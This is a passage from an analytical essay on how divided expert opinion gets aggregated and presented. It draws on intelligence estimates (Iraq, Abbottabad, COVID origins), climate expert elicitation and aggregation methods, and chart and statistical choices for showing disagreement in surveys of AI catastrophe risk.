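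The directive also distinguishes likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from confidence, which is how good the basis for the judgment is. Anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing on heads. Someone might also give 50% for an election in a country they know nothing about, but with very low confidence. To avoid confusing the two, the directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

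The November 2007 estimate on Iran, an early one under the new rules, began with a page explaining its terms. The agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. A note in brackets said that the Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the whole programme. They disagreed only about how confident to be, so a count of agencies for and against the judgment would have missed their dissent.

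### Abbottabad, 2011

In spring 2011, officials estimated the probability that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Their estimates ranged from 30% or 40% to 95%, as Friedman and Zeckhauser (2015) report in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, gave about 60%. He told President Obama that the people with higher figures had no information he lacked. He said they had spent years successfully hunting terrorists, while he and others had lived through the mistake about Iraq.

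Obama found the discussion confusing and called the odds fifty-fifty. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist, argued in a radio interview published by WUSF (2014) that calling it a coin flip implicitly gave the most weight to the lowest estimates, which he considered the least credible. Arithmetic supports his point about the weights. If one person says 40% and another says 80%, an average of 50% requires giving the first estimate three times as much weight as the second. If a third person says 95%, the 40% estimate needs even more weight.

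Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that analysts can always condense a range of probabilities into a single figure, which is clearer but logically no different. If the choice is between raiding now and never raiding, the expected benefit of a raid depends on the overall probability that bin Laden is at the site, so a president who faces several estimates has to weigh them somehow and may as well do it openly. Friedman therefore recommended presenting a weighted average of people's views, together with a clear statement of confidence.

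Friedman and Zeckhauser want confidence to describe how much new information might change the estimate. Suppose the weighted average is 70%. If no further evidence is likely, the president gains nothing by waiting. But suppose a better photograph, expected next week, has a two-thirds chance of raising the figure to 95% and a one-third chance of lowering it to 20%. Today's figure is still 70%, but waiting might be worthwhile if bin Laden is unlikely to leave in the meantime. The president cannot tell which of these situations he is in from a report that the estimates range from 40% to 95%.

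The proposal would have helped Obama, but it leaves open who chooses the weights. Friedman treats the lowest estimates as the least credible, while someone who remembered Iraq might have trusted them most. If the analysts set the weights before the briefing, they settle that argument without the president seeing it. Showing the separate estimates and reasons beside the average would easily avoid this. If Morell was right that everybody had the same information, averaging discards little evidence. The case is harder when experts hold different models of the world, a problem climate scientists have debated at length.

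Friedman and Zeckhauser took Obama to have concluded that the odds were about even. Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, thinks Obama's later remarks show that he had not, since he said in an interview that he had been getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". On this reading, Obama said "fifty-fifty" to admit that nobody knew, and he made his decision without pretending to know. That is a plausible account of what he meant, but a president would still need to weigh the estimates, since one who thought the chance was 5% would presumably not have ordered the raid.

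Bin Laden was in the compound when American forces raided it on 2 May 2011. This counts a little in favour of the people who had said 95%, but it hardly discredits those who had said 40%, because an event with a 40% chance happens two times in five.

Friedman thinks the official rules have not solved the problem. Hamilton College's *Confronting the Fog of War* quotes him describing the guidelines as "sort of using numbers, sort of not", and reports his view that many people confuse a probability with confidence in it. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) add in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that analysts and decision makers often struggle to define confidence at all. In *Assessing Uncertainty*, an earlier article on nearly 400 declassified estimates, they argued that the usual methods try to eliminate uncertainty when they should measure it.

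### The origin of COVID-19

Since 2021 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) has published a count of the agencies' opinions on how the COVID-19 pandemic began. The two main hypotheses are that the first person caught the virus naturally from an animal, and that the infection came from an incident linked to a laboratory, most likely the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

| Count | Natural origin | Laboratory incident | Undecided |
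|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 2 agencies | 1 agency | Most agencies |
| August 2021 | 4 agencies and the Council, low confidence | 1 agency, moderate confidence | 3 agencies |
| June 2023 | 4 agencies and the Council | FBI and Energy Department | CIA and one other |
| January 2025 | 4 agencies and the Council | FBI (moderate), Energy Department (low) and CIA (low) | 1 agency |

The first row comes from FDD (2021), and the next two from ODNI's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* (2021) and the report that ODNI (2023) declassified. The last comes from a memo of 17 January 2025, which contains the latest public count. ODNI released the memo in June 2026 after the campaign group U.S. Right to Know sued. ODNI's accompanying letter (2026) lists seven other agencies and departments that withheld information. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent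 COVID origins study* reports that two agencies had changed their confidence in some judgments, but ODNI blacked out their names. The confidence levels in the last row come from Hart (2026), in *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter article that favours the laboratory explanation and quotes a less heavily redacted copy of the memo. The entry for the remaining undecided agency comes from the Daily Caller News Foundation.

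Someone could accurately report that the natural explanation for COVID-19 has more support, or that the FBI, the CIA and the Energy Department all favour a laboratory incident. Neither statement gives a probability. An agency that thinks a laboratory incident 51% likely and one that thinks it 90% likely each add one to the count. The CIA's move from "undecided" to "low confidence" raised the number of agencies favouring a laboratory incident from two to three, but *The CIA believes COVID most likely originated from a lab* (Klepper, 2025) reports that the move did not result from new intelligence. The agency's estimate of the probability may have changed very little.

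The 2021 assessment also combines confidence and likelihood, which the directive forbids. It describes agencies as assessing "with low confidence" that a natural origin was "most likely". Readers could take this to mean a probability only slightly above one half, or a high probability based on weak evidence.

Counting agencies also hides disagreement within each agency, just as a group's median forecast hides disagreement within the group. At the three undecided agencies in 2021, some analysts favoured a natural origin, some favoured a laboratory origin and some thought the two equally likely. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe* describes a 2020 study in which Defense Intelligence Agency scientists found it plausible that an engineered virus had escaped from the institute. ODNI's 2021 summary did not refer to the study.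 The four agencies that favour a natural origin have never been publicly identified, so outsiders can't tell whether they include the agencies that know most about viruses.

The assessments are more useful on the reasons for the disagreement. Analysts who favoured a natural origin noted that earlier coronavirus outbreaks had come from animals, that Wuhan's markets sold live mammals, and that hunters, farmers and traders far outnumber laboratory workers. They also thought that Chinese officials had not known of the virus before the outbreak. Analysts who favoured a laboratory incident stressed that the first known cases were all in Wuhan, although the closest known bat viruses came from distant Yunnan. Researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology collected samples across China and, these analysts thought, sometimes worked without adequate precautions.

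ODNI attributed most of the disagreement to the different weight that agencies gave to intelligence reports, scientific papers and the gaps in both. It also named the evidence that would settle the matter, such as proof that a Wuhan laboratory had the virus or a close relative before the pandemic. This is more informative than the count because it identifies the crux, the question whose answer would change both sides' views.

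All agencies agreed that the virus was not a biological weapon, and by 2023 almost all of them thought it was not genetically engineered. The 2021 report addresses both questions first, which keeps readers from assuming that the agencies disagree about everything.

### What recorded dissent costs

Readers may ignore a dissent. In July 2003 an official told reporters that neither President Bush nor his national security adviser had read the whole estimate on Iraq, and that they did not read footnotes in a 90-page document. This may explain how they missed INR's doubts about African uranium, which Bush had mentioned in his State of the Union address that January. Better placement would help with that problem, but the disagreement about the nuclear programme was in the opening pages and still had little effect.

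Permission to dissent can also encourage agencies to protect themselves. An agency that records a reservation can point to it if the majority turns out to be wrong, and one that reports low confidence can hardly be badly wrong. In August 2021 only one of the eight agencies had more than low confidence in its view of the pandemic's origin. The others may have been hedging, but the evidence was poor, and a count of agencies doesn't show whether they were being cautious or protecting themselves. If each agency gave a probability, its record over many estimates would show whether it was habitually too cautious. Few estimates contain probabilities that anyone could score, partly because Kent lost his argument for attaching numbers to words of probability.

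Dissents may also serve an agency's interests. The Air Force, which gave the high figure for Soviet missiles in 1961, wanted more missiles of its own. Naming the dissenting agency lets readers take such interests into account, which is a good reason to prefer named dissents to phrases like "some analysts believe".

Leaders can also choose the opinion that suits them. In 2002 officials built their case on the majority's view of the tubes. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, published documents under the title *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. She presented the laboratory origin as established and accused career officials of politicising the earlier assessments. That month her office also released the memo in which four agencies and the Council still favoured a natural origin. The White House web page *Lab Leak* (2025) calls a leak the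 "true origins" of the disease. Al Jazeera's *البيت الأبيض يكشف خيوطا جديدة عن انتشار فيروس كورونا* (2026) pointed out that the earlier intelligence assessments had remained divided.

Leaders can also exaggerate or ignore a single agreed text, but recorded dissent at least lets others check what they say. The Senate committee could judge the claims about Iraq against INR's alternative view in the original estimate, and Al Jazeera could compare the White House's account with the published division between agencies.

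The check works only if people can see the dissent in time. Congress authorised the war in Iraq within two weeks of the estimate, when its members could read the dissents but the public could not. The White House released INR's view in July 2003, four months after the invasion. In June 2004 the CIA gave the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, a copy of the estimate with almost every page blank (National Security Archive, 2006).

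## Climate experts' estimates reported one by one

Intelligence agencies record dissents mostly in words, so readers can rarely tell how probable each side thinks its view is. Climate researchers have sometimes published every expert's full probability distribution. They collect these through expert elicitation, a formal procedure for getting probability judgments from experts one at a time. Since the 1990s, they have argued over whether to combine the distributions.

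### Sixteen separate answers

In 1995 Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and the physicist David Keith published *Subjective Judgments by Climate Experts*, based on interviews with 16 American climate scientists. One question was about climate sensitivity, which is how much the average global temperature would eventually rise if the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled.

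Such interviews take months to prepare and several hours each to conduct, according to Morgan's *Characterizing and Dealing With Uncertainty* (2003). The interviewer asks for the extremes first and the best estimate last, because people who start from one number tend to stay too close to it. The interviewer also challenges the extremes, because experts, like other people, usually give ranges that are too narrow. For over two decades, physicists' recommended range for the speed of light did not include the value they now accept. In an example from Morgan's *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a colleague gives 45 minutes as the longest possible drive to the airport. Asked whether it has ever taken longer, he remembers a 60-minute drive that made him miss a flight, and he raises his maximum to 65.

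Morgan and Keith showed the 16 distributions as bars, one above the other, and did not combine them into one curve. Fifteen of the experts largely agreed, while the other gave a narrow range far below theirs, close to zero warming.

Pooling the estimates would have hidden the disagreement, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 15 experts each expect 3 °C of warming with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, and one expects 0.3 °C with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C. The pooled mean is 2.8 °C, so the dissenter hardly affects it. The pooled chance of less than 0.7 °C of warming is 12%, but 15 of the experts put that chance at about 6% and the other puts it at 98%.

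The separate bars also showed that experts could agree on one quantity but disagree on a closely related one. CCSP's *Methods for Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft chapter of a report that Morgan led for the US Climate Change Science Program, notes that the experts differed much more about the temperature difference between the poles and the equator than about climate sensitivity. Climate sensitivity was more widely discussed, so some of the agreement about it may have come from familiarity with the usual answer. In a 2001 elicitation on forests, the experts did not even agree on whether a doubling of carbon dioxide would increase or reduce the carbon stored there. An average of such answers could be near zero, which would look like a forecast of no change.

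Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues (2010), in *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories*, interviewed 14 leading climate scientists about three scenarios for the future heating effect of greenhouse gases and other influences. Even for a moderate increase by 2050, the experts' medians for warming since 2000 ranged from 0.8 to 1.8 °C, and some experts' interquartile ranges did not overlap. But all 14 named the behaviour of clouds as the largest source of their uncertainty, so research on clouds would be useful whichever expert was right.

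Even one curve per expert may overstate what the expert knows. Millner, Calel and colleagues (2013), in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?*, asked 29 climate scientists for probability distributions and then offered them choices between bets. Someone whose median for climate sensitivity is 3 °C should be as willing to bet that the true value is above 3 °C as to bet on drawing a red ball from an urn of 50 red and 50 blue. Five of the 29 made choices that no single set of probabilities could explain. This was more common among those who also disliked unknown odds in a test with urns alone (three of nine, against two of twenty). Millner and colleagues conclude that some scientists' knowledge is too ambiguous for one curve, but the evidence is weak, since their own test shows that such a difference would arise by chance about 8% of the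 time.

### What consensus statements left out

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research for governments, asks its authors to agree on one text. Its 2007 report projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 cm by the end of the century. The range excluded future rapid changes in ice-sheet flow, because the authors thought the research did not yet support a number for them. The 2001 report had given 9 to 88 cm, so a hurried reader could easily conclude that the danger had shrunk.

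Later that year Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill, Mort Webster and Shardul Agrawala criticised this approach in *The Limits of Consensus*, a short article in *Science*. They accepted that consensus had given the IPCC its credibility, but argued that it can leave out or play down extreme outcomes, which policymakers also need to know about. The 2007 report did mention the exclusion, but people quote ranges more readily than the notes attached to them, and a range without the most disputed process makes the scientists look more certain than they were.

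CCSP compares the 90% ranges from an elicitation of 24 experts on aerosols, tiny airborne particles that mostly cool the planet, with the 90% range in the IPCC's 2007 report. Thirteen experts gave a lower limit clearly below the IPCC's, and seven gave an upper limit above the IPCC's, which suggests that the IPCC's range was too narrow. But the experts answered in 2005, so the IPCC may have had evidence that they lacked.

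Agreement on a word can hide even more disagreement, as Sherman Kent found with "serious possibility". In 1997 Morgan asked members of a committee advising the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) what probabilities they meant by "likely" and "not likely" when discussing whether a chemical causes cancer. Morgan reports that the lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by a factor of ten thousand, and that one member's "likely" could overlap with another's "not likely".

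### Keith's argument against combining

In his 1996 essay *When Is It Appropriate to Combine Expert Judgments?*, Keith argued that combining them is rarely appropriate.

An equal-weight average treats the share of experts who hold a view as the probability that the view is correct, but Keith denied that the two are proportional. Organisers of an elicitation choose experts to cover the main schools of thought, not as a random sample, so adding a second member of one school would move the average without adding any evidence about the climate. CCSP also notes that an outlier may be right and everybody else wrong.

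Averaging works well when experts agree on how the system works and their errors partly cancel, as when ten people read the same thermometer. It works badly when they hold different models of the system. Suppose one glaciologist thinks the ice sheets will melt slowly and the sea will rise by 0.5 m, while another thinks they will collapse and it will rise by 2 m. The average is 1.25 m, a rise that neither model produces.

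Keith therefore wanted analysts to work through the decision separately under each expert's view and see whether the choice changes. Suppose a city can build a wall for any of the three heights, and a flood over the top would cost $20 billion.

| Wall built for a rise of | Cost of wall | Total cost if the ice melts slowly | Total cost if it collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | $1bn | $1bn | $21bn |
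| 1.25 m | $2bn | $2bn | $22bn |
| 2 m | $4bn | $4bn | $4bn |

The wall built for the average costs more than the low wall whichever expert is right. The disagreement matters because the low wall is cheapest under the first expert's model and the high wall is cheapest under the second's, so the city should find out more about it. If a flood cost only $2 billion, the low wall would be cheapest under both models, and the city could ignore the disagreement.

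When the choice does change, Keith's method gives no way to decide. The city could look for a plan acceptable under both models, such as a low wall on foundations strong enough for a higher one. The published version of Morgan's report, the U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Best Practice Approaches for Characterizing, Communicating, and Incorporating Scientific Uncertainty* (2009), discusses such "resilient" and "adaptive" strategies as well as the usual search for the best choice.

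Pooling the experts' distributions would avoid the problem caused by averaging the two heights. The pooled distribution would keep both heights, with a 50% chance of each. The expected total cost would then be $11 billion for the low wall, $12 billion for the middle one and $4 billion for the high one, so the city would correctly avoid the middle wall. But the 50% came from inviting one expert from each school. The separate analysis shows that the high wall is the better choice if the chance of collapse is above 15%, so the city does not need to know whether it is 30% or 70%.

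*Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (Morgan, 2014) revisits when it makes sense to combine experts' judgments. In slides based partly on that article, Morgan advises displaying the range of judgments, because experts may rely on such different models that the combined distribution represents nobody's opinion. He adds that analysts should definitely not feed a combined distribution into a non-linear model, one whose output is not proportional to its input.

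That last rule is too strict if taken literally. If a model has one uncertain input, running the whole pooled distribution through it gives exactly the average of the experts' separate results. Problems arise when a model has several inputs and the analyst pools each one separately. Suppose past warming equals the heating effect of human activity, in watts per square metre, times the warming that each watt causes. One expert estimates 1 watt and 1.2 °C per watt, and another estimates 2 watts and 0.6 °C per watt. Both reproduce an observed warming of 1.2 °C. But if the analyst pools the two inputs separately and then combines them at random, half of the combinations give 0.6 °C or 2.4 °C, which both experts know to be wrong.

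### Fine particles

The EPA used a version of Keith's method when it tightened its limits on fine particles, which come mainly from burning fuel and can cause early death. Avoided deaths make up most of the estimated benefits of such rules, so the estimates depend heavily on how many deaths a given reduction in particles would prevent. In 2006 the agency's contractors interviewed 12 experts on that question, and the agency calculated the benefits of its new standard separately for each expert's answer.

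The estimated annual benefits in 2020 ranged from roughly $9 billion using the least optimistic expert's estimate to about $75 billion using the most optimistic. The estimated cost was about $5.4 billion, so the standard was worth its cost under every expert's estimate. A single average would have led to the same conclusion, but it would not have shown that the conclusion held for every expert. The eightfold spread would have mattered more in choosing between this standard and a stricter, more expensive one.

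### Cooke's test questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology and the research institute Resources for the Future, thinks analysts should combine experts' estimates, but first check how good the experts are. Each expert answers test questions from their own field whose answers the organisers know but the experts don't. For each question, the expert gives a median, a value with a 5% chance of being too high and a value with a 5% chance of being too low.

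If an expert judges their own uncertainty well, about 5% of the true values should fall below the low figure, 45% between it and the median, 45% between the median and the high figure, and 5% above that. Cooke's accuracy score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least as large by chance. If an expert answers ten questions and the true values fall into the four bands as 1, 4, 4 and 1, the score is about 0.83. If another expert gives very narrow ranges and the values fall as 4, 1, 1 and 4, the score is about 0.000005.

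The method multiplies this accuracy score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, and the product determines the expert's weight. Narrow ranges can raise the second score only a few times, so the overconfident expert gets practically no weight. The second score is necessary because the accuracy score doesn't measure how much an expert knows, and someone who gives very wide but well-judged ranges can do well on accuracy.

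Cooke objects that equal weights assume experts do not differ in skill. In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) called this assumption the Random Expert Hypothesis and tested it on 49 studies. They repeatedly shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel to see how much scores would differ through luck alone. Scores differed far more in the real panels than in the shuffled ones, so some experts are consistently better than others. This is strong evidence against ignoring performance, at least on questions similar to those in the tests.

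### The ice sheets

In 2019 Jonathan Bamber, a glaciologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues used Cooke's method to estimate how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets would add to sea level, a question the IPCC had left out in 2007. They asked 22 experts, weighted each expert's answers by performance on test questions and published a pooled distribution.

| Warming by 2100 | Median rise from ice sheets | Rise with a 5% chance of being exceeded |
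|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5 °C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

After adding the expansion of warmer water and the melting of smaller glaciers, they concluded that a total rise of more than 2 m by 2100 was plausible enough for planners to consider. An engineer can use such a table directly, since the job is usually to choose a height that the sea has only a small chance of passing. But the 5% chance of more than 178 cm could mean that every expert gave it about 5%, or that experts with a tenth of the panel's weight gave it 50% and the rest gave it almost no chance. In the second case, a planner would want to know why those few experts gave such a high estimate.

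Supporters of Cooke's method have a practical reason for wanting one distribution. Each expert's opinion tends to help some interested parties and hurt others, so an official who picks among 22 separate answers can easily pick the convenient one. This is harder if everyone accepts a scoring rule before the experts answer. Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, also complains that people often invoke "deep uncertainty" to avoid giving numbers, and so can't carry the uncertainty through a chain of reasoning. This is a fair criticism of people who refuse to give probabilities, but it doesn't apply to Morgan and Keith, who do collect them.

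Critics doubt that test questions can settle a dispute between models. CCSP notes that Cooke's group had mostly worked on well-defined topics, and that other specialists were not persuaded that experts should be weighted by their test answers. Nobody has measured the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet. Organisers can test glaciologists on existing measurements of the ice, but two people could do equally well on those while relying on opposite theories of how it will behave in a warmer world.

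Supporters of Cooke's method can answer that its tests measure how well experts judge their own uncertainty, that this skill probably carries over to similar questions, and that equal weights aren't based on any test. This argument is convincing for questions close to the test questions and much less so for distant ones. If no suitable test questions exist, the method can't score the experts, and an analyst who still wants one curve has to use equal weights or personal judgment. The experts' separate distributions would be available either way.

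For AI catastrophe, organisers could easily write test questions about benchmark scores or company spending. But in the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on resolved questions had almost no correlation with their long-range forecasts. Weighting participants by their accuracy on those questions would probably have changed the pooled risk estimate very little, while making it look better tested than it was.

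Morgan also doubts that every subject has experts who can predict outcomes. He thinks this ability is more open to question the more an outcome depends on how people and societies behave, rather than on well-tested science. Forecasts of AI catastrophe depend heavily on what companies and governments will do, so by this standard even reporting each expert's distribution separately may show only how their guesses differ.

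## Charts for divided expert opinion, and how readers take them

Morgan and Keith could show every climate expert's answer because 16 bars fit on a page. The 2023 AI Impacts survey had 2,778 respondents, so any chart of its results has to simplify them. Some popular charts hide disagreement among experts, and others can suggest disagreement that doesn't exist.

### Two panels with the same box plot

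A box plot draws a box from the lower quartile of the answers to the upper quartile, with a line at the median. Lines called whiskers run from the box to the lowest and highest answers, excluding any that a fixed rule treats as outliers. The two panels below each have eight forecasters, with their answers in percent.

| Panel | Answers |
|---|---|
| Even | 0, 4, 6, 8, 12, 14, 16, 20 |
| Split | 0, 5, 5, 5, 15, 15, 15, 20 |

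Both panels have a median of 10%, quartiles of 5% and 15%, and whiskers that reach 0% and 20%, so their box plots are identical. (The quartiles here are the medians of the lower four answers and the upper four. Some software interpolates instead and would draw the even panel's box from 5.5% to 14.5%, a difference few readers would notice.) Both means are also 10%. But in the split panel, six of the eight forecasters answered 5% or 15%, and nobody answered in between. The box covers that gap, with the median line in the middle of it.

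The box plot fails here because it is designed for answers that form one cluster, apart from outliers, as Montalcini and Rousseeuw (2025) explain in *The bixplot*. It can hide patterns in real surveys as well. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, box plots show researchers' estimates of how much less AI would have progressed over ten years if, for example, researchers had put in half the effort. The survey team received many more answers of 0% and 100% than it expected, and suspected that some people had misunderstood the question. The team mentions this in the text, but the box plots don't show it.

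### Dots, histograms and curves

A dot plot puts one dot on the axis for each answer and stacks equal answers. The split panel has two columns of three dots, with a single dot at each end, so every answer is visible. This works for eight people, or for the 19 officials in the Federal Reserve's chart, but thousands of dots overlap or form very tall stacks.

A histogram shows how many answers fall in each of several ranges, or bins. The table lists the counts for the two panels, from the lowest bin to the highest.

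| Bins | Even panel | Split panel |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points wide | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| 5 points wide, answers on an edge go up | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1, 3, 0, 4 |
| 5 points wide, answers on an edge go down | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4, 0, 3, 1 |

With wide bins, the panels look the same. Narrower bins show the gap, but its position depends on whether an answer of exactly 5% belongs to the bin above or the one below. This matters a lot in surveys of AI risk, because so many people answer with round numbers, which are also the obvious places to put bin edges. Edges at 2.5%, 7.5%, 12.5% and so on avoid the problem by keeping the common answers inside the bins.

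Bins can also be too narrow. One-point bins would turn the AI Impacts data into spikes at round numbers. A reader might take the spikes at 5% and 10% for two groups with different views, when they only reflect how people round.

Some surveys, including the one in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, ask respondents to choose a probability range, so no chart can recover their exact estimates. If the lowest range is 0–20%, someone who thinks the risk is one in a million ticks the same box as someone who thinks it is 19%.

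A density curve avoids bins by replacing each answer with a small bell curve and adding the curves together. Its shape depends on how wide the analyst makes the bell curves. For the split panel, a standard deviation of 4 points produces two peaks with a shallow valley between them. At 6 points, the valley disappears and the curve has one peak at 10%, an answer that nobody gave. A density curve also looks as smooth for eight people as for eight thousand.

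Density curves smooth the data, so they blur clusters of identical answers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine-learning researchers, used them to show the probabilities that respondents gave to various long-run effects of AI. About 11% of respondents gave zero probability to a neutral or bad outcome. A density curve spreads these zeros over nearby values such as 1% and 2% and, unless the software cuts it off, over impossible values below zero.

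A single peak in any of these charts does not rule out two overlapping camps. If two equally large groups each follow a bell curve of the same width, their combined curve has two peaks only when the centres are more than two standard deviations apart. *Analyzing the Fine Structure of Distributions* (2019) tested this with artificial data by moving one bell curve gradually away from another. The second peak became visible at a distance of 2.4 (presumably in standard deviations) in several kinds of density plot, and at 2.5 in histograms. One software package's violin plot, which mirrors a density curve around a central line, did not show it at all.

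A cumulative curve shows, for each value on the axis, the share of respondents who answered that value or less, so it needs no bins or smoothing. The split panel's curve rises to one half at 5%, stays flat until 15% and then rises again. The flat stretch is the gap between the two groups of answers. Readers can also see what share of respondents answered below 10%, or below any other figure. But most people find a hump easier to spot than a change in steepness.

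Unlike these charts, the one AI Impacts drew for its question about the long-run effects of AI shows how unsure each person is. It has one thin vertical bar per respondent, divided into five colours, one for each outcome. The height of each colour is the probability the person gave that outcome. The chart shows that many people are neither optimists nor pessimists, since 64% gave some probability to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome.

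The chart shows 800 respondents, drawn at random from the 2,704 who answered. AI Impacts sorted them from most to least optimistic using a weighted sum of their probabilities. Sorting makes almost any group look like a smooth slope, so camps are hard to see. It can also put someone who gives 50% to an extremely good outcome and 50% to an extremely bad one next to someone who is certain that the effect will be neutral. A 1% chance of disaster appears as a strip too thin to notice.

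AI Impacts charted forecasts of when human-level machines will arrive, drawing individual forecasts as thin lines behind the pooled ones. The thin lines show how much the forecasts differ, but they overlap too much for readers to follow any single one.

### Choosing the axis

On a 20 cm linear axis from 0% to 100%, an answer of 1% is 2 mm from the left edge and an answer of 0.1% is 0.2 mm from it, so all the answers of 1% or less clump together. A logarithmic axis gives every factor of ten the same length, so 0.1%, 1% and 10% are evenly spaced. The 2022 tournament's data on AI extinction needed such an axis.

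A logarithmic axis compresses the top of the range, so 10% and 90% are as close together as 1% and 9%. A log-odds axis stretches both ends, so 90% and 99% are as far apart as 1% and 10%. It is the better choice for a group that includes both Yann LeCun, whose estimate is close to 0%, and Roman Yampolskiy, whose estimate is close to 100%.

Neither a logarithmic axis nor a log-odds axis can show answers of exactly 0%, such as some of the tournament's, and a log-odds axis can't show 100% either. The most honest way to show these answers is in a separate column at the edge of the chart, labeled with the number of people in it. The column for 0% will still mix people who consider the event impossible with people who would have typed 0.01% if the form had encouraged decimals.

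### When one bell curve looks like two camps

The post *Various AI doom pathways (and how likely they are)* describes the answers to an online poll about extinction through AI as strongly bimodal. It concludes that people must be using fundamentally different methods to estimate p(doom), since small disagreements would produce a single bell curve. One commenter objected that open-ended options at the ends of a scale can by themselves produce two peaks, and thought the results fitted a single bell curve in log-odds, centred on about 8% with a standard deviation of 5.

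Suppose a poll offers four options, with boundaries at 1%, 50% and 99%. The natural logarithm of the odds is −4.6 at 1%, 0 at 50% and 4.6 at 99%. So each middle option is 4.6 units wide, while "under 1%" covers everything below −4.6. The table shows how a group would answer if its log-odds followed a single bell curve.

| Option | Centre 50%, standard deviation 5 | Centre 50%, standard deviation 10 | Centre 8%, standard deviation 5 |
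|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 18% | 32% | 34% |
| 1–50% | 32% | 18% | 35% |
| 50–99% | 32% | 18% | 23% |
| Over 99% | 18% | 32% | 8% |

The group with a standard deviation of 10 appears to have two camps, although its opinions form one bell curve. But a standard deviation of 10 is so large that about a third of the group would put the odds beyond 22,000 to 1, for or against. So with boundaries at 1% and 99%, two humps are at least some evidence of real camps. They would be much weaker evidence with boundaries at 10% and 90%, where a standard deviation of 5 is enough to produce them.

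The commenter's own curve, in the last column, has no second hump with these answer options, but it does when the middle options are narrower. If the range from 10% to 90% is split into ten-point bins, the curve puts 34% of people under 1%, about 3% in each bin between 30% and 80%, and 17% above 90%. The explanation is therefore possible, but whether it works depends on the exact options.

A four-option poll can hardly show whether opinion is split or follows a bell curve. Its shares must add up to 100%, so they contain only three independent numbers, and a bell curve uses two of them for its centre and width, which leaves one to test the fit. Organisers who want to know should collect exact figures. Either way, respondents disagree greatly, since a log-odds standard deviation of 5 means that many of their odds differ by factors of thousands.

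### Testing for two peaks

The most common test for a single peak is the dip test, which the statisticians John and Pamela Hartigan published in 1985. It takes the cumulative curve of the answers, F, and finds the one-peaked cumulative curve, G, that fits it best. The dip, D, is the largest vertical distance that remains between them:

D = min over one-peaked G of ( max over x of |F(x) − G(x)| )

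For the panel with five people at 0.1% and five at 20%, the cumulative curve jumps by 0.5 at each of these values. A one-peaked curve can jump only at its peak, so at the other jump it must differ from the panel's curve by at least 0.25, half the jump's height. The dip is therefore 0.25, the largest value possible.

Round numbers can distort the test's result in the same way. If 20% of respondents answer exactly 5% and another 20% answer exactly 10%, the dip is at least 0.1. That is far larger than chance would produce in a sample of a thousand, so the test would reject a single peak even though people at 5% and 10% hardly form two camps. Analysts can reduce the problem by first moving each answer a small random distance, roughly as far as people usually round.

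In small panels, gaps often appear by chance. If ten people's answers are drawn at random, with every value between 0% and 20% equally likely, there is a 47% chance that at least one pair of neighbouring answers will be 5 or more points apart. Montalcini and Rousseeuw's software therefore doesn't look for clusters in fewer than 30 answers unless the user changes the setting. The 2022 tournament had 29 AI experts, one below that minimum. With 30 or more answers, the software runs the dip test and draws a separate box for each cluster if one-peaked data would produce so large a dip less than 1% of the time.

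The result also depends on the axis, since the same answers can have one peak when plotted in log-odds and two when plotted in percentages. An analyst should choose the axis before running the test and report the choice.

### Marking who gave which answer

Colouring the answers by profession or background can help explain a split. In Montalcini and Rousseeuw's example, the bill lengths of penguins on one island form two clusters. Males and females each have two clusters when separated, so sex can't explain the split. An analyst could use the same check to see whether superforecasters and AI experts form the two camps in a panel. If both groups appear in both camps, something else must divide them, as the rather similar answers across professions in LEAP would suggest.

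Labels also change how much weight readers give to a dissenter. In an experiment in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, participants' average trust in a scientist who disagreed with a claim was 5.52 if the scientist had relevant expertise and 3.39 if the expertise was unrelated. A vested interest lowered trust from 4.95 to 3.96. Marking some dots on a chart as "AI company staff" would probably have a similar effect. That is useful if the label matters to the question, but it also lets the chart's maker influence which camp readers believe.

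### How readers interpret averages and intervals

*MetaExplorer* (2023), which presents a tool for comparing studies, cites findings that people widely misread intervals. The width of an interval's bar does not represent a probability, so *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (2023) replaced it in its experiments with a bar that does. The error bars in AI Impacts' chart of answers on extinction show the standard error, which, like a confidence interval, describes the precision of the average. For the general wording of the question in 2023, the standard error was only about 0.6 percentage points, although the answers had a standard deviation of 23 points.

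*Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) reports a similar finding from an experiment with ordinary readers. Confidence intervals, which concern the average, misled them more than prediction intervals, which show where individual outcomes are likely to fall. In a survey of experts, the range of answers is the equivalent of a prediction interval.

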